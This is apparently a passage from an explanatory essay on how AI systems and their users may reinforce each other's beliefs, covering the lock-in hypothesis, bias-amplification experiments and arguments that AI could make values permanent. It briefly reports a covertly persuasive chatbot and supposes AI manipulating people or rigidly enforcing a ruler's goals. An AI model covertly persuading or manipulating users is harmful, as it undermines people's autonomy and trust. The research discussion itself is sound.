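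### Do models and their users reinforce each other's beliefs?

If AI models learn from users and users learn from models, the loop might strengthen whatever most people already think. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2024) demonstrated the effect in a laboratory. Participants judged whether groups of faces looked mostly happy or mostly sad, and called 53 per cent of the groups sad, though only half were. An AI trained on their answers called 65 per cent sad. New participants initially called 50 per cent sad, but this rose to about 56 per cent when they saw that AI's judgements.

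Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, examined the loop in three ways. They began with a mathematical model in which many people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes imperfect observations and consults an AI whose estimate is based on what everyone tells it. She doesn't realize that the AI's answer already reflects her opinion, so she counts that opinion twice. The AI then learns from her increased confidence.

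Whether the people and the AI reach the truth depends on how much they trust one another. Let *N* − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's view, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's view as much as one's own. If (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is greater than 1, nobody does, however much evidence they collect, because new evidence adds up steadily while an old opinion gains weight each time it passes from the people to the AI and back. At a value of 1.1, an old opinion would count about 117 times as much after 50 of these round trips.

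The result assumes that people never talk to one another and that the AI has no evidence of its own. Under those assumptions, the two weights need only exceed 0.1 each in a group of 100 people, which looks alarmingly easy. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people trust each source less as a group grows.

They then used a small OpenAI model to simulate 100 people, who consulted an "authority" that summarized their opinions. The topics came from real online debates, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. On all four topics, the group ended up close to one extreme. Real people might well be more stubborn, since the simulated people had instructions on how much to trust the authority.

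The third part used real conversations from 167,062 people who, over about a year, used a website that gave free access to ChatGPT and recorded what they typed. Qiu and colleagues extracted the ideas in the messages and arranged them in a tree, with related ideas on the same branch. Messages count as diverse if two ideas picked at random usually lie on distant branches. The researchers focused on ideas about morals, politics and religion.

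The results were mixed. Diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5, an older model. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards each of the three times the site switched to a newly trained version. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred. People may have started using a new version for different tasks, and the ideas in someone's requests are only a rough guide to what they value.

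In an eight-week experiment, a covertly persuasive chatbot barely changed people's opinions, which gives some reason to doubt that ordinary use changes people quickly. But that chatbot was set up to counter what people believed, and a feedback loop that reinforced their beliefs might meet less resistance. Even a very small effect could matter if it continued for decades among a billion users, and no experiment has lasted long enough to test this.

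### Could values become permanent?

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research organization Forethought, MacAskill (2025) argues that events in the near future could shape values for a very long time, because people may gain more control over the future and disruption may become less common. Past rulers died, and their successors often wanted something else. Advanced AI could keep a copy of a ruler's or a constitution's goals indefinitely and enforce them without officials who might change their minds. People might also be able to choose the values of later generations or digital beings.

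New technologies have repeatedly disrupted old arrangements, as when cheap factory cloth helped to end footbinding in Chinese villages. If AI speeds up invention until little remains to discover, such disruptions could become rare. MacAskill also describes a "lock-in escape velocity": a group might not need permanent control at the start if it could keep control long enough to acquire technology that would extend it further. These are arguments about effects nobody can measure in advance, and they depend on AI systems that are more capable and more faithful to their instructions than any government has ever had.

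The Soviet Union's collapse gives some support to people who expect values to stay fluid. Its government controlled schools, newspapers and courts for about seventy years, but still fell when many of its own officials stopped believing in it. MacAskill could reply that it fell because it relied on people, and that AI would change this. Jedlička expects people to resist being steered, and AI to develop differently in the United States, Europe and China because their institutions differ. Companies also advertise different values. Elon Musk, for example, has promoted his company's chatbot, Grok, as "anti-woke". Such rivalry makes a single worldwide set of values less likely, but several countries could each lock in their own.

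*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that change could also come from imitation, because people whom AI manipulates into wasting their lives will visibly do badly and others will copy those who are doing well. This is Mill's argument for experiments in living, and it works only if people can still recognize a life that is going well. One of the paper's defenders answers that culture largely determines what people want, so whoever produces most of the culture also influences whom people admire.

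MacAskill's proposals for keeping options open include explicitly temporary commitments. An early example is in the United States Constitution, which barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. Article V, which sets out how to amend the Constitution, protected this limit on Congress from amendment until the same year. Congress passed a ban that took effect on the first day of 1808. Article V also protects each state's equal vote in the Senate, but with no end date, and that rule is still in force.
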